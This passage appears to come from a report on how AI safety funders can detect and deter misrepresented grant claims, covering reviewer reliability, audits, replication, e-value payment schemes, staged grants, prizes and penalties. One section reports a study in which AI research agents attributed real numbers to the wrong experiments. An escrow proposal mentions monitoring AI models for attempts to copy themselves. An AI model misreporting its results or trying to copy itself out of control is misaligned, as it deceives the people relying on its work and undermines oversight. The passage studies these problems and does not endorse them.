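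*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, found high agreement among reviewers for a European Union research programme, even before they discussed the proposals. But reviewers can agree closely without being able to tell projects apart, for example if they give nearly everything a high score. Reviewers' scores at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, were the closest together and also the least reliable.

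None of these researchers planted false claims in the applications, so their studies don't measure how often reviewers would notice one. The studies still give a funder good reason not to rely on one expert's general impression of a project's value. Reviewers would probably give more consistent answers to narrower questions, such as whether the applicant has measured the method's effect on general ability. Hesselberg and colleagues also recommend clearer criteria, though they expect only modest gains.

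### What a flag is worth

Suppose 20 of a funder's 100 projects are misrepresented, and its reviewers flag 60 per cent of these and 15 per cent of the 80 sound projects. They would flag 12 misrepresented projects and 12 sound ones, so half of the flagged projects would be sound.

If only 5 of the 100 projects are misrepresented, reviewers with the same accuracy would flag 3 of those and about 14 of the 95 sound projects. A funder that rejected every flagged project would turn away about 14 honest teams to stop 3 dishonest or careless ones, and would still fund the other 2 misrepresented projects.

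A flag multiplies the odds that a project is misrepresented by the rate at which reviewers flag misrepresented projects, divided by the rate at which they flag sound ones. Here that is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4. Odds of 20 to 80 therefore become 80 to 80, a probability of 50 per cent, while odds of 5 to 95 become 20 to 95, a probability of only 17 per cent.

A second review of the same kind is of limited help. If another reviewer with the same error rates looked at the 17 flagged projects, she would flag about two of the misrepresented ones and two of the honest ones. This assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, but both might distrust the same unusual method or unknown applicant, which would make the second review less useful.

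The funder learns more from a check that honest projects almost never fail. Suppose it asks for the records of each experiment and finds a serious mismatch with the application in 60 per cent of misrepresented projects but only 1 per cent of honest ones. A mismatch then multiplies the odds of misrepresentation by 60, which raises a 5 per cent probability to about 76 per cent. A reviewer's flag is most useful for deciding where to look for such evidence, and the applicant should get a chance to explain what the funder finds.

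### References and progress reports

Former colleagues can answer questions that a proposal leaves open. If a group presents its work on faster training as research on controllable AI, someone who left the group last year may know that it had planned the same experiments before the funder announced any funding. A referee may also know that an early version failed or that a company had offered to pay. Grantmakers should ask about these facts directly, because asking whether the project is promising invites general praise.

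Referees can't report what the applicant kept secret from everyone, and they have their own interests. A friend may play down a failure, a rival may exaggerate one, and someone who hopes to be hired by the group has a reason to be kind. A funder that contacts only the people the applicant names will mostly hear from friends.

A good reputation is also weak evidence about a particular project. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most when rating the investigator, where the reliability of three reviewers' ratings was roughly 0.3. They suggest that reviewers may be counting publications and past grants, which would make their judgements consistent but not necessarily accurate. A researcher with an excellent record in machine learning can relabel a project as safety research as easily as anyone else, and probably more convincingly.

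After the award, the funder relies mostly on the recipient's own reports. American federal agencies read these reports and visit recipients. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) notes, however, that the agencies tend to look for fraud more than for poor performance, and rarely take money back. In one of its examples, the housing department paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing. Some housing officials used the cameras to track tenants, including with facial recognition, and used the recordings to justify evictions. When members of Congress complained, the department found that the officials had broken no rules. A progress report could have accurately listed every camera bought and installed without revealing how the cameras were used.

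An AI safety group can likewise report truthfully that it has hired staff and published papers, without mentioning that the work that mattered for safety has stalled. Funders can catch more by asking for facts that the group could hide only by lying, such as a list of every experiment it started, including those it abandoned, and any improvement it noticed in a model's general ability. Some recipients will still lie, but their lies will be in writing, and an inspector can later compare the list with the group's files.

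### Inspecting code, data and spending

With access to a team's files, an inspector can look for the 200 experiments the team reported, or find the five models on which its safeguard failed. But quick inspections can miss a lot. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found that some of their numbers were real but belonged to a different experiment than the one described. An agent might measure a success rate on a small model and report it for a large one. An automated check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributed numbers. Claude's check for the Corrigibility Research Fund, which compared an applicant's stated number of tests with the number in the software, has the same weakness.

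The researchers then built a stricter checker to trace each number to the experiment that produced it. Human judges agreed that 78 of the 85 claims it certified were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and anyone who treated the rest as false would have been wrong more often than right. This is the false-alarm problem again, and it will matter more as honest researchers hand more of their experiments to AI agents.

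Financial records have gaps too. An invoice shows how much computing power a laboratory bought, but not whether the laboratory used it to study deception or to train a commercial model. An inspector needs the computers' logs to find that out. Staff usually fill in their own timesheets, so the inspector should compare these with the logs and with what people published or released at the time. Together, these records can reveal money spent on other work, at least where the grant restricted how the recipient could use it.

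Recipients can delete embarrassing files before an inspection. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, suggests that researchers publish a list of digital fingerprints of their key files when they release their results, so that anyone can detect later changes. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it won't reveal a failed experiment that researchers deleted before making the list. Navaie would also let researchers withhold files that could help someone misuse AI, if they publicly record what kind of material they are withholding and why, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Vetted outsiders could inspect some of this material in private. Without such rules, a dishonest recipient could avoid inspection by calling its files dangerous.

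Even a perfect inspection would usually miss relabelling, because the code, data and accounts are all real. It could reveal a concealed spillover only if the inspector also tested the method's effect on general ability.

### Independent replication

In a replication, another team repeats an experiment to see whether it gets the same result. Some replicators also try to make the result fail, for instance by attacking a safeguard in ways its inventors didn't try. Replication can expose a false result whatever its cause, so a failed replication doesn't prove dishonesty. The original team may have been careless or unlucky, or the second team may have made a mistake. Relabelled work is likely to replicate well, since its experiments are often sound.

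Such checks seem to be uncommon in alignment research. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers: four on training from human feedback, three on testing and attacking models, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. With no cases in a sample of n, the upper limit is

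z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96, which here gives 3.84 ÷ 13.84. A quarter of all alignment papers could therefore cite independent checks and a sample of ten might still contain none.

That interval accounts only for sampling error. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody can tell how often a second coder would have disagreed. The measure also misses replications that other teams carry out after a paper is published, because the paper can't cite them. The result is reasonable evidence that papers rarely come with outside verification, but weaker evidence that nobody ever verifies them. Nine of the ten papers did seriously discuss their limitations or the remaining risk. Navaie is preparing a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

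Navaie also proposes a rubric that funders could use to judge how easily an outsider could check a piece of research. It covers eight practices, including openness, full reporting of failures, independent verification and a clear account of uncertainty. Each gets 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if it meets a written standard. For independent verification, a paper gets 1 if its own team tested the claim thoroughly and 2 if a separate team replicated the result or attacked it in a structured way. A paper can also get 2 if the researchers released everything needed for a hostile test and there is either a clear plan for one or evidence that someone has used the material. When in doubt, the scorer gives the lower mark.

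To see whether people could apply the rubric consistently, Navaie scored eight influential papers, separate from the ten in the pilot, and a second person scored three of them. The two gave the same mark in 83 per cent of 24 cases. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, but three papers are very few, and Navaie had written the rubric and chosen the papers. The article describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but the averages in its table are 0.75 for human feedback and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. "Near zero" is too harsh, because a score of 1 under the rubric means good internal testing without an outside check.

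For a funder worried about existential risk, the rubric's larger limitation is that it covers only how well researchers documented and tested their claims. A group that relabelled its work on faster training as safety research could still get full marks if it reported its failures, let outsiders attack its results and met the other written standards, because no standard covers whether the group would have done the same work anyway.

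### Choosing projects at random

Navaie proposes random spot-audits, because a persuasive applicant has little to fear if funders inspect only projects that look suspicious. Funders and publishers would select some finished projects, compare the files with what the researchers said about them, and publish the overall results. An outside team would also try to replicate a fixed share of the most consequential claims, such as that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe. A lottery would decide which claims to test, so researchers couldn't put forward only their strongest results. Navaie also suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims.

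Random audits would also help show how common misrepresentation is, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Suppose several funders together audited 60 randomly chosen grants and found serious misrepresentation in 6. Their best estimate would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 20 per cent. That range is still wide. In the false-alarm calculation, a flag was wrong five times out of six at the low end of the range and right half the time at the high end. The estimate would also leave out any misrepresentation the auditors couldn't detect, so they would need to interview people about earlier plans as well as read files.

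No funder has yet tested the full proposal, and Navaie accepts that well-resourced groups might learn to produce convincing but empty paperwork. Small-scale spot-audits could still be worth trying, because even a few dozen would give funders evidence where they now have to guess.

### Tips from insiders

Insiders are often the only people who know that a project has been relabelled. A research assistant may have seen the proposal under its old title, heard the group leader say that the method's real value was commercial, or spent a grant-funded year working on a product. Examining the published code would not reveal these facts.

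A funder can't count on colleagues to report misrepresented safety claims. Someone who reports a supervisor risks losing a reference and perhaps a career, and in a team of four the source of an anonymous tip is easy to guess. Some governments pay rewards to whistleblowers, which gives them a reason to take these risks. Many safety grants go to single researchers, who have no colleagues to notice a problem. Tips can also be mistaken or malicious, and a junior colleague may mistake a sensible change of plan for a breach of the grant. A funder should treat a tip as it would a reviewer's flag, by looking for records that would settle the matter, which is easier if the informant can name a document or a date.

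Funders can encourage tips about misrepresented safety claims by giving every member of a funded team a contact who had no part in approving the grant. A grantmaker who championed the project may not welcome such a tip, and team members may know that the grantmaker is friends with the person they would be reporting.

### Who should choose and pay the reviewer

All of these checks rely on people willing to report bad news. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied what happens when those people depend on the organisation they are checking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the usual cost of taking and analysing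 the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The state already had rules against this. It could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But when independent teams measured pollution at a sample of these plants, they found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it.

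Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

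Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, which is strong evidence that the incentives changed their behaviour. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. The researchers introduced the four parts of the system together, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed, although the second-year results suggest that paying for accuracy helped.

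An AI safety funder can copy much of this. It should choose the reviewer, pay a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, and have someone else repeat a sample of the reviews. If a recipient commissions its own audit, the funder should give a favourable result less weight, even when the auditor is reputable.

Assigning reviewers at random is harder in a field where most of the experts know one another. After excluding a recipient's friends, former colleagues, rivals and likely employers, a funder may have nobody left who understands the work. Reviewers may also want a grant from the same funder, and hesitate to embarrass the grantmaker who backed the project. The grantmaker who approved a grant therefore shouldn't choose who reviews the work. Several funders could instead pay jointly for a shared pool of reviewers, run by an administrator who didn't approve any of the grants. The administrator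 would exclude reviewers with close ties to the recipient and choose at random from the rest.

Funders can also divide the work so that they need fewer insiders. The engineers who repeated the readings in Gujarat came from colleges that never audited that class of plant, so they weren't competing for those plants' business. Similarly, a software engineer or statistician from outside AI safety could check whether a team's results match its logs, and an accountant could check how the money was spent. The funder would then need safety specialists only to judge whether the work matters for existential risk.

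The comparison with pollution is also weakest for that last judgement. Two engineers who sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar readings, so the researchers could reward auditors for matching the second measurement. But experts may honestly disagree about a project's safety relevance, and paying them to match would give each a reason to guess the common opinion and withhold an unusual doubt. Funders should pay for accuracy only on questions that a second person can settle from the records, and pay a flat fee for opinions about what the work is worth.

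## Grant terms that make a false claim unprofitable

Besides reviewing and auditing applications, a funder can set grant terms that discourage people with weak projects from applying. Economists call this screening, and it is the usual remedy for adverse selection. An insurer, for example, can offer a cheap policy that leaves the customer to pay for small accidents. The policy tends to attract only careful drivers, so the insurer learns who is careful without investigating anyone.

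### A bet on a useless drug

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to drug approval. In its example, a company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. An effective drug has an 80 per cent chance of passing, and a useless one has a 5 per cent chance. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect $5 million from the trial. It would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million and would gain $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would then be useless, although the test is as strict as before.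 The regulator could deter companies with useless drugs by cutting the chance that such a drug passes to 0.5 per cent.

In general, let p₀ be a weak project's chance of passing, R the reward for passing and C the applicant's own cost. Bluffing doesn't pay if

p₀R ≤ C.

How strict the test should be therefore depends on how much money is at stake. Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of American drug regulation, assuming that the trials cost $50 million. If a drug must succeed in two trials, a useless one has a 0.0625 per cent chance of approval, and bluffing pays only if the drug would earn more than $80 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance is almost 5 per cent, and bluffing starts to pay at about $1 billion. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and reputational damage, which would deter some bluffers.

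They also prove that a regulator who doesn't know how many applicants are weak can protect itself against the worst case only by following this rule. If bluffing is profitable, the harm from a large enough number of bluffers will outweigh any good the system does. AI safety funders are in much the same position, because nobody has measured how many of their applicants misrepresent their projects.

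The argument assumes that applicants know how good their projects are. A researcher who sincerely overrates a weak project will think she has a good chance of passing and apply anyway, so screening mostly deters people who know they are bluffing. The argument also assumes that the company can decide whether to run the trial but can't make up the results. If applicants could invent their results, p₀ would be close to 1 and hardly any cost would deter them. A funder should therefore run the test itself or have someone independent do it.

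### Paying in proportion to the evidence

A funder that wants to pay more for stronger evidence, instead of setting a single pass mark, can use an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here that hypothesis is that the project is weak. If the funder pays the applicant's cost multiplied by the e-value, an applicant with a weak project gets back no more than that cost on average. Bates and colleagues show that, conversely, any payment scheme that makes bluffing unprofitable is an e-value multiplied by the applicant's cost.

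One way to get an e-value is to divide the probability of a result if the drug works by its probability if it doesn't. In the drug example, a pass gives 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and a failure gives 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. If the drug is useless, the e-value averages 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1, so on average the company only gets back the $10 million it spent. If the drug works, the e-value averages about 12.8, which returns $128 million. The company is in effect betting on its own drug, at odds that would be fair if the drug were useless.

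Applicants are often unsure whether their projects will work. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) show in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* that a principal can find out how confident applicants are by offering them a choice of terms. Here is an invented menu for a safety funder.

| | Easier test, larger stake | Harder test, smaller stake |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's cost | $40,000 | $10,000 |
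| Reward for passing | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance that a sound project passes | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that a weak project passes | 5% | 1% |

A team that privately gives its project an 80 per cent chance of being sound expects to gain $25,000 from the easier test and $14,100 from the harder one, so it takes the easier test. A team that puts the chance at 50 per cent expects $2,500 and $5,250 respectively, so it takes the harder test. At 20 per cent, a team would expect to lose money on both and doesn't apply. The funder therefore gives the harder test to the more doubtful project without having to ask anyone for an honest opinion. Shi and colleagues prove that a well-designed menu can do this at almost no extra cost to the principal. But they assume that applicants care only about average gains, and a confident researcher who can't afford to lose $40,000 might choose the smaller stake.

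### What a bluffing applicant expects

Suppose that applying for a grant takes $20,000 of work and the award is worth $500,000 to the applicant. (This is usually less than the size of the grant, because the recipient has to spend the money on research.) If reviewers reject nine out of ten weak projects, an applicant who bluffs about a weak project still expects to gain 0.10 × $500,000 − $20,000 = $30,000. Bluffing stops being worthwhile only when the chance of success falls below $20,000 ÷ $500,000, or 4 per cent.

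The funder could instead raise the cost of applying to $50,000, for example by demanding a much longer proposal. The weak applicant would then no longer expect a profit. An applicant with a good project and a 40 per cent chance of success would still expect to gain $150,000, but would have a 60 per cent chance of losing $50,000. A large laboratory can absorb that loss. A researcher with $60,000 in savings would probably end up with $10,000, and could sensibly decide not to apply. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that when applicants dislike risk, the rule still keeps out the weak ones but may also deter some good ones.

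*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) argues that a regulator should count as errors both the bad products it approves and the good products that never reach it. The loss of good products is worst where the reward is small compared with the cost of applying, as with drugs for rare diseases. If the grant above were worth only $100,000, even the applicant with a 40 per cent chance would lose money on average by spending $50,000 to apply. High application costs would therefore do the most harm to small grants, which are often the ones newcomers need.

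Hossain and colleagues also let developers choose how many patients to test. In their model, a developer who applies despite knowing that its product is worse than the existing treatment chooses the smallest trial allowed, because more data would probably expose it. A funder that wants to make applying more demanding should therefore require a larger test, which helps good projects stand out, rather than more paperwork, which burdens every applicant equally.

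Refunds can ease the burden on good applicants. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a regulator that refunds part of a developer's trial costs if the product succeeds, while the developer runs the trial in stages and can stop early. In simulations based on antibiotics, this combination increased the benefit to society by more than 35 per cent compared with standard trials. If the safety funder refunded the $50,000 to every grant winner, the good applicant's average cost would fall to $30,000. Weak applicants would gain a little too, so the funder would have to keep their chance of success below about 9 per cent instead of 10. The refund wouldn't help applicants who can't raise the $50,000 up front.

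Competition can also put off good applicants. In *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts*, Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026) design rules for sharing a budget among many applicants while limiting the share that goes to weak ones. They found that an applicant with strong evidence may still lose money by entering, because rivals whose evidence grows faster can take nearly the whole budget. To prevent this, they cap how much evidence counts. A funder could similarly give no extra credit once a team has shown convincingly that its method works.

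### When applying costs almost nothing

Screening applicants by the effort an application takes gets harder as AI reduces that effort. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher describes giving an OpenAI writing tool a funder's criteria, some advice on good applications, and the title and aim of a failed proposal. After about twenty further prompts, the researcher thought the result could win funding with a little polishing. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. In Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, James Wilsdon, who worked on the analysis, says AI probably explains a significant part of the increase. The rise began soon after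 the launch of ChatGPT, which fits his explanation, although tighter research budgets may have contributed.

If AI cuts the cost of applying from $20,000 to $1,000, bluffing for a $500,000 award is profitable on average whenever the chance of success is above 0.2 per cent. Reviewers are unlikely to catch enough bluffs to keep the chance below that.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study the same problem in hiring. The employer in their model can see applicants' work histories but has to learn about their other qualities from reports, which some applicants can inflate more easily than others. As these differences grow, the best policy comes close to hiring on work history alone. The employer still makes limited use of reports, hiring people with strong histories directly and offering some of the others a second way in through a demanding report.

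A safety funder could copy this by funding proven groups on their record and letting newcomers qualify through a test. A respected machine learning group that has relabelled its existing work could also seek funding on its record, so the funder should look for a record of useful safety research, not just good research.

*Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) suggests leaving some decisions partly to chance. When the highest score wins everything, a little exaggeration can make the difference between a full award and nothing. In the paper's model, the principal (here, the funder) often does better by drawing lots among applicants of similar quality, with better odds for the better ones, because the lottery leaves each of them little to gain by exaggerating. The funder loses little by sometimes choosing a slightly worse applicant. The loss would be even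 smaller for research grants, since reviewers can barely rank the best proposals. But a lottery doesn't keep out a weak project that has reached the final pool.

According to *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), a more precise test can leave an institution worse off, because applicants respond by working harder to look good. A university that relied less on standard tests, for example, might save its applicants a lot of wasteful preparation.

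### Short first grants and staged payments

Splitting the award works better than raising the cost of applying. Suppose the funder replaces its $500,000 award with a first grant worth $50,000 and, after a check on early results, a second worth $450,000. A sound project has an 80 per cent chance of passing the check, and a weak one has a 5 per cent chance. An applicant with a weak project and a 10 per cent chance of winning the first grant now expects

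0.10 × ($50,000 + 0.05 × $450,000) = $7,250.

This is well below the $20,000 cost of applying. For bluffing to be worthwhile, the applicant would need about a 28 per cent chance of winning the first grant, compared with 4 per cent for the single award. An applicant with a sound project and a 40 per cent chance of the first grant can still expect $164,000, down from $200,000.

The improvement depends on the quality of the check. If half of the weak projects passed it, the bluffer would expect $27,500 and would apply again. Cheap applications also weaken the effect, because at $1,000 each, the first grant alone would justify applying. Even then, the funder would lose much less on most weak projects than with a single large award.

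Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, give a general rule for payments in stages. The principal promises a payment r₁ when the evidence, measured by a running version of the e-value, first reaches a level a₁, then r₂ at a higher level a₂, and so on. If the project is weak, the chance that its evidence ever reaches level a is at most 1/a, whenever the agent decides to stop. Bluffing is therefore unprofitable if

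r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C.

The two-stage grant fits this rule. A weak project has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the first payment and a 1 in 200 chance of reaching the second, so its expected payments are $5,000 and $2,250, which together are below the $20,000 limit. Late payments can be large because weak projects rarely reach them. Money paid regardless of the evidence counts in full toward the limit, so giving $50,000 to everyone who spent $20,000 on an application would break the rule.

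Short grants have drawbacks. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. A good researcher may not leave a permanent job for a three-month grant. Frequent checks also give recipients a reason to choose work with quick, visible results. A sensible first grant would last until the first experiment that could change the funder's mind. That might take three months for a test of a safeguard and much longer for a new theory.

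### Prizes for finished work

With a prize, researchers pay for the whole project themselves and the funder pays only if it likes the result. If a weak project costs $100,000 and the prize is worth $500,000, bluffing is profitable only if judges would accept such projects more than 20 per cent of the time. Judges can keep that rate below 20 per cent much more easily than below 4 per cent, and they also have finished work to assess instead of a plan.

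Again, the drawback is that good researchers without money can't take part, so prizes are best for problems that need more thought than equipment. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* lists a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Someone can work on this with a pen and paper. But prizes screen entrants less well when entries cost little to produce, and AI can now write plausible essays on the subject very cheaply.

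Prizes are also weak against relabelling. Only the extra cost of entering matters in the rule, and a group that would have done the research anyway pays only to write it up in the funder's terms. Even an expensive project may therefore cost almost nothing to enter. The funder can make relabelling harder by announcing a narrow problem in advance, preferably one that no company has a reason to solve.

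### The Resolution grant

Resolution says that Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant six weeks after their first conversation and will be Resolution's only funder at first. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July 2026, a month after Resolution's founding. About a third of the grant, $52 million, depends on hiring and computing needs.

The conditions protect Coefficient from paying for staff Resolution can't find or computers it doesn't need. This is useful because Resolution is new and hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. But the conditions don't depend on whether its research is relevant to safety. Under the rule for staged payments, success in hiring would count as evidence at a level barely above 1, so the conditions would do almost nothing to deter a bluffer.

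Coefficient probably didn't need such terms to screen Resolution's founders. They include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured university post to work on alignment. People who only wanted funding would be less likely to make such sacrifices before asking for money.

It would also be hard to write a better condition based on scientific success. Resolution plans either to make progress towards alignment that people can have more confidence in, or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and both would be valuable. If the $52 million depended on progress, Resolution would have a large financial reason to play down any obstacle it found. Coefficient could instead have tied some of the money to conditions that an honest organisation could meet whatever it discovered, such as publishing its failed approaches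 and letting an outside team test its main results.

### Money in escrow

A more radical proposal appeared on an online forum in May 2026. *We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* argues that donors rely too much on reputation and on reports written after the fact. It proposes that donors put their money in escrow and release it only when a laboratory proves what its computers have been doing.

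Every chip would have an identity number, and sensors would compare its records with the electricity it used, so a laboratory couldn't hide risky work on undeclared machines. The laboratory would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Separate software, running in a sealed part of the hardware, would monitor the AI models for forbidden actions such as attempts to copy themselves. If the software found a violation or the records didn't match, the system would freeze the grant money within milliseconds. Laboratories that agreed to these terms would get larger payments sooner and cheaper insurance.

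A commenter replied that the proposal was aimed at the wrong recipients. Philanthropic grants mostly go to university groups, nonprofits and small teams, while the leading AI laboratories pay for safety work from their revenue. Freezing grants would therefore have little effect on those laboratories, which are the proposal's main concern. The commenter thought that checking computing hardware was very promising, but mainly as a way for governments to regulate advanced AI.

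The reply is right about where most of the money goes, although Coefficient's 2017 grant to OpenAI was an exception. But its conclusion that the principal-agent problem doesn't really describe AI safety grants is too strong, because a small nonprofit also knows more about its work than its funder does.

A bigger difficulty is that the hardware could prove only which computations took place, so it would miss relabelling, as inspections of code and data do. For a theorist, there might be almost no computation to verify. The system would be most useful against recipients who spend a computing budget on other work, and this use could become more important as Coefficient encourages recipients to request larger computing budgets. But ordinary computer logs would catch much of that misuse for far less money, without the risk that a faulty sensor stops someone's salary.

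### Work that nobody can score yet

All of these terms depend on a test that sound projects pass more often than weak ones. If p₁ is a sound project's chance of passing, the funder needs terms for which

p₀R ≤ C < p₁R.

The left side keeps weak applicants out, and the right side makes it worthwhile for good ones to apply. If both kinds of project are equally likely to pass, no combination of reward and cost can satisfy both conditions, because any terms that deter weak applicants will also deter good ones.

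Some of the most valuable safety research may be impossible to verify for years. Nobody can yet test whether a method will keep a superintelligent system honest, and results on weaker systems may not carry over. Resolution argues that theoretical work offers more ways to check progress than experimental work aimed at raising scores. This is partly true, since a mathematician or a computer can check a proof. But a correct proof can rest on assumptions that no real AI system will meet, and judging those assumptions is a matter of opinion.

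A funder that paid only for evidence it could score would lose some of the research it most wants. It can still set strict terms for the parts of a project whose claims can be checked, such as a new safeguard or a tool for finding deception. But if a research programme won't produce an informative result until its eighth year, the funder can't pay by results for the first seven. It has to decide whether to fund the programme by judging the researchers and their argument for the work.

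## Penalties, reputation and the law

A funder who learns of a false claim after paying for it can still make the recipient regret it, and applicants who expect this have less reason to make such claims. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time on something else. If the offence brings in Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, the chance of conviction is p, and U is how much the offender values a given sum, the expected value of the offence is

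pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Suppose a recipient cares only about its average gain. It gains G from a false claim and, if the funder finds out, loses G and a further amount F. The claim is then worth (1 − p)G − pF on average, so it doesn't pay if

F > G(1 − p)/p.

| Chance that the funder finds out | Further loss needed | For a gain of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the gain | $9.5 million |
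| 10% | 9 times the gain | $4.5 million |
| 25% | 3 times the gain | $1.5 million |
| 50% | The same as the gain | $500,000 |

At a 10 per cent chance of detection (p), the further loss (F) has to be more than nine times the gain (G), and most recipients don't own that much. Threatening to take more than they own adds no deterrence. The condition also assumes that the funder gets the gain back. If the recipient has already spent it on salaries and can't return it, F must exceed G/p, or ten times the gain.

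A funder could save money on investigations by checking rarely and punishing severely, but this may deter less than checking more often with milder penalties. Becker shows that halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment makes no difference to deterrence if offenders care only about the average outcome. But he cites data on seven serious crimes in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. He also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very harsh. A grantmaker might similarly keep quiet about a suspicion if reporting it would end someone's career.

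### Losing future grants

A damaged reputation can cost a recipient more than it could ever pay in cash. If a recipient caught making a false claim loses both the current grant, worth G, and future grants worth 3G, false claims are unprofitable on average when the chance of detection is above 25 per cent.

A loss of 3G is plausible for an established group. If it has a 75 per cent chance of winning each renewal and closes after the first refusal, it can expect 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3 more grants. In general, if r is the chance of each renewal and all the grants are worth the same, the group stands to lose Gr/(1 − r), and the deterrence condition becomes

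p + r > 1.

Any chance of detection above 10 per cent would therefore deter a group with a 90 per cent chance of renewal. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because people usually care less about a grant they might win in eight years than about one they could win now.

The funder can impose this penalty just by stopping payment, without having to collect any money or persuade a court. The researchers may also lose job offers and collaborators, which would make the penalty larger than the lost grants alone.

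Reputation deters false claims much less when a recipient expects to leave the field soon. Someone on a six-month fellowship who plans to join an AI company afterwards has an r close to zero, so only near-certain detection would make a false claim unprofitable. The same is true of a nonprofit that expects to close when its grant ends.

Deterrence also depends on funders talking to one another. If the established group would get half of its future grants from funders who never hear what happened, it stands to lose only 1.5G, and the chance of detection has to be above 40 per cent to deter it. AI safety has been fairly well protected from this problem because one foundation supplies so much of the money. As OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's staff give more, recipients who lose one funder will have more places to go. Funders could share their findings, but a mistaken accusation would then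 reach every funder an honest researcher might apply to, so they should share only documented facts and the researcher's reply.

If only one group can do a certain kind of research, a funder that cuts it off loses the research too. The group knows this, so it may doubt a threat to withdraw all its funding. The grantmaker who backed the group may also be reluctant to admit a mistake. A threat to stop one project or refuse to fund one researcher is more believable, because the funder can carry it out without abandoning the whole organisation.

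### Audits of village roads

There is good experimental evidence that a higher chance of audit reduces the misuse of money. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads, typically with government grants of around $8,800. Each village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

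After the villagers had finished the roads, engineers dug ten small holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Because some sand blows off trucks even without theft, he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses. On average, about 24 per cent of the spending was missing.

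Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken calculated that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits. But almost 20 per cent of the money was still missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely proved theft, and few village officials were prosecuted. In the deterrence condition, p is therefore the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor finds something the funder can act on. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some of them replaced theft with nepotism.

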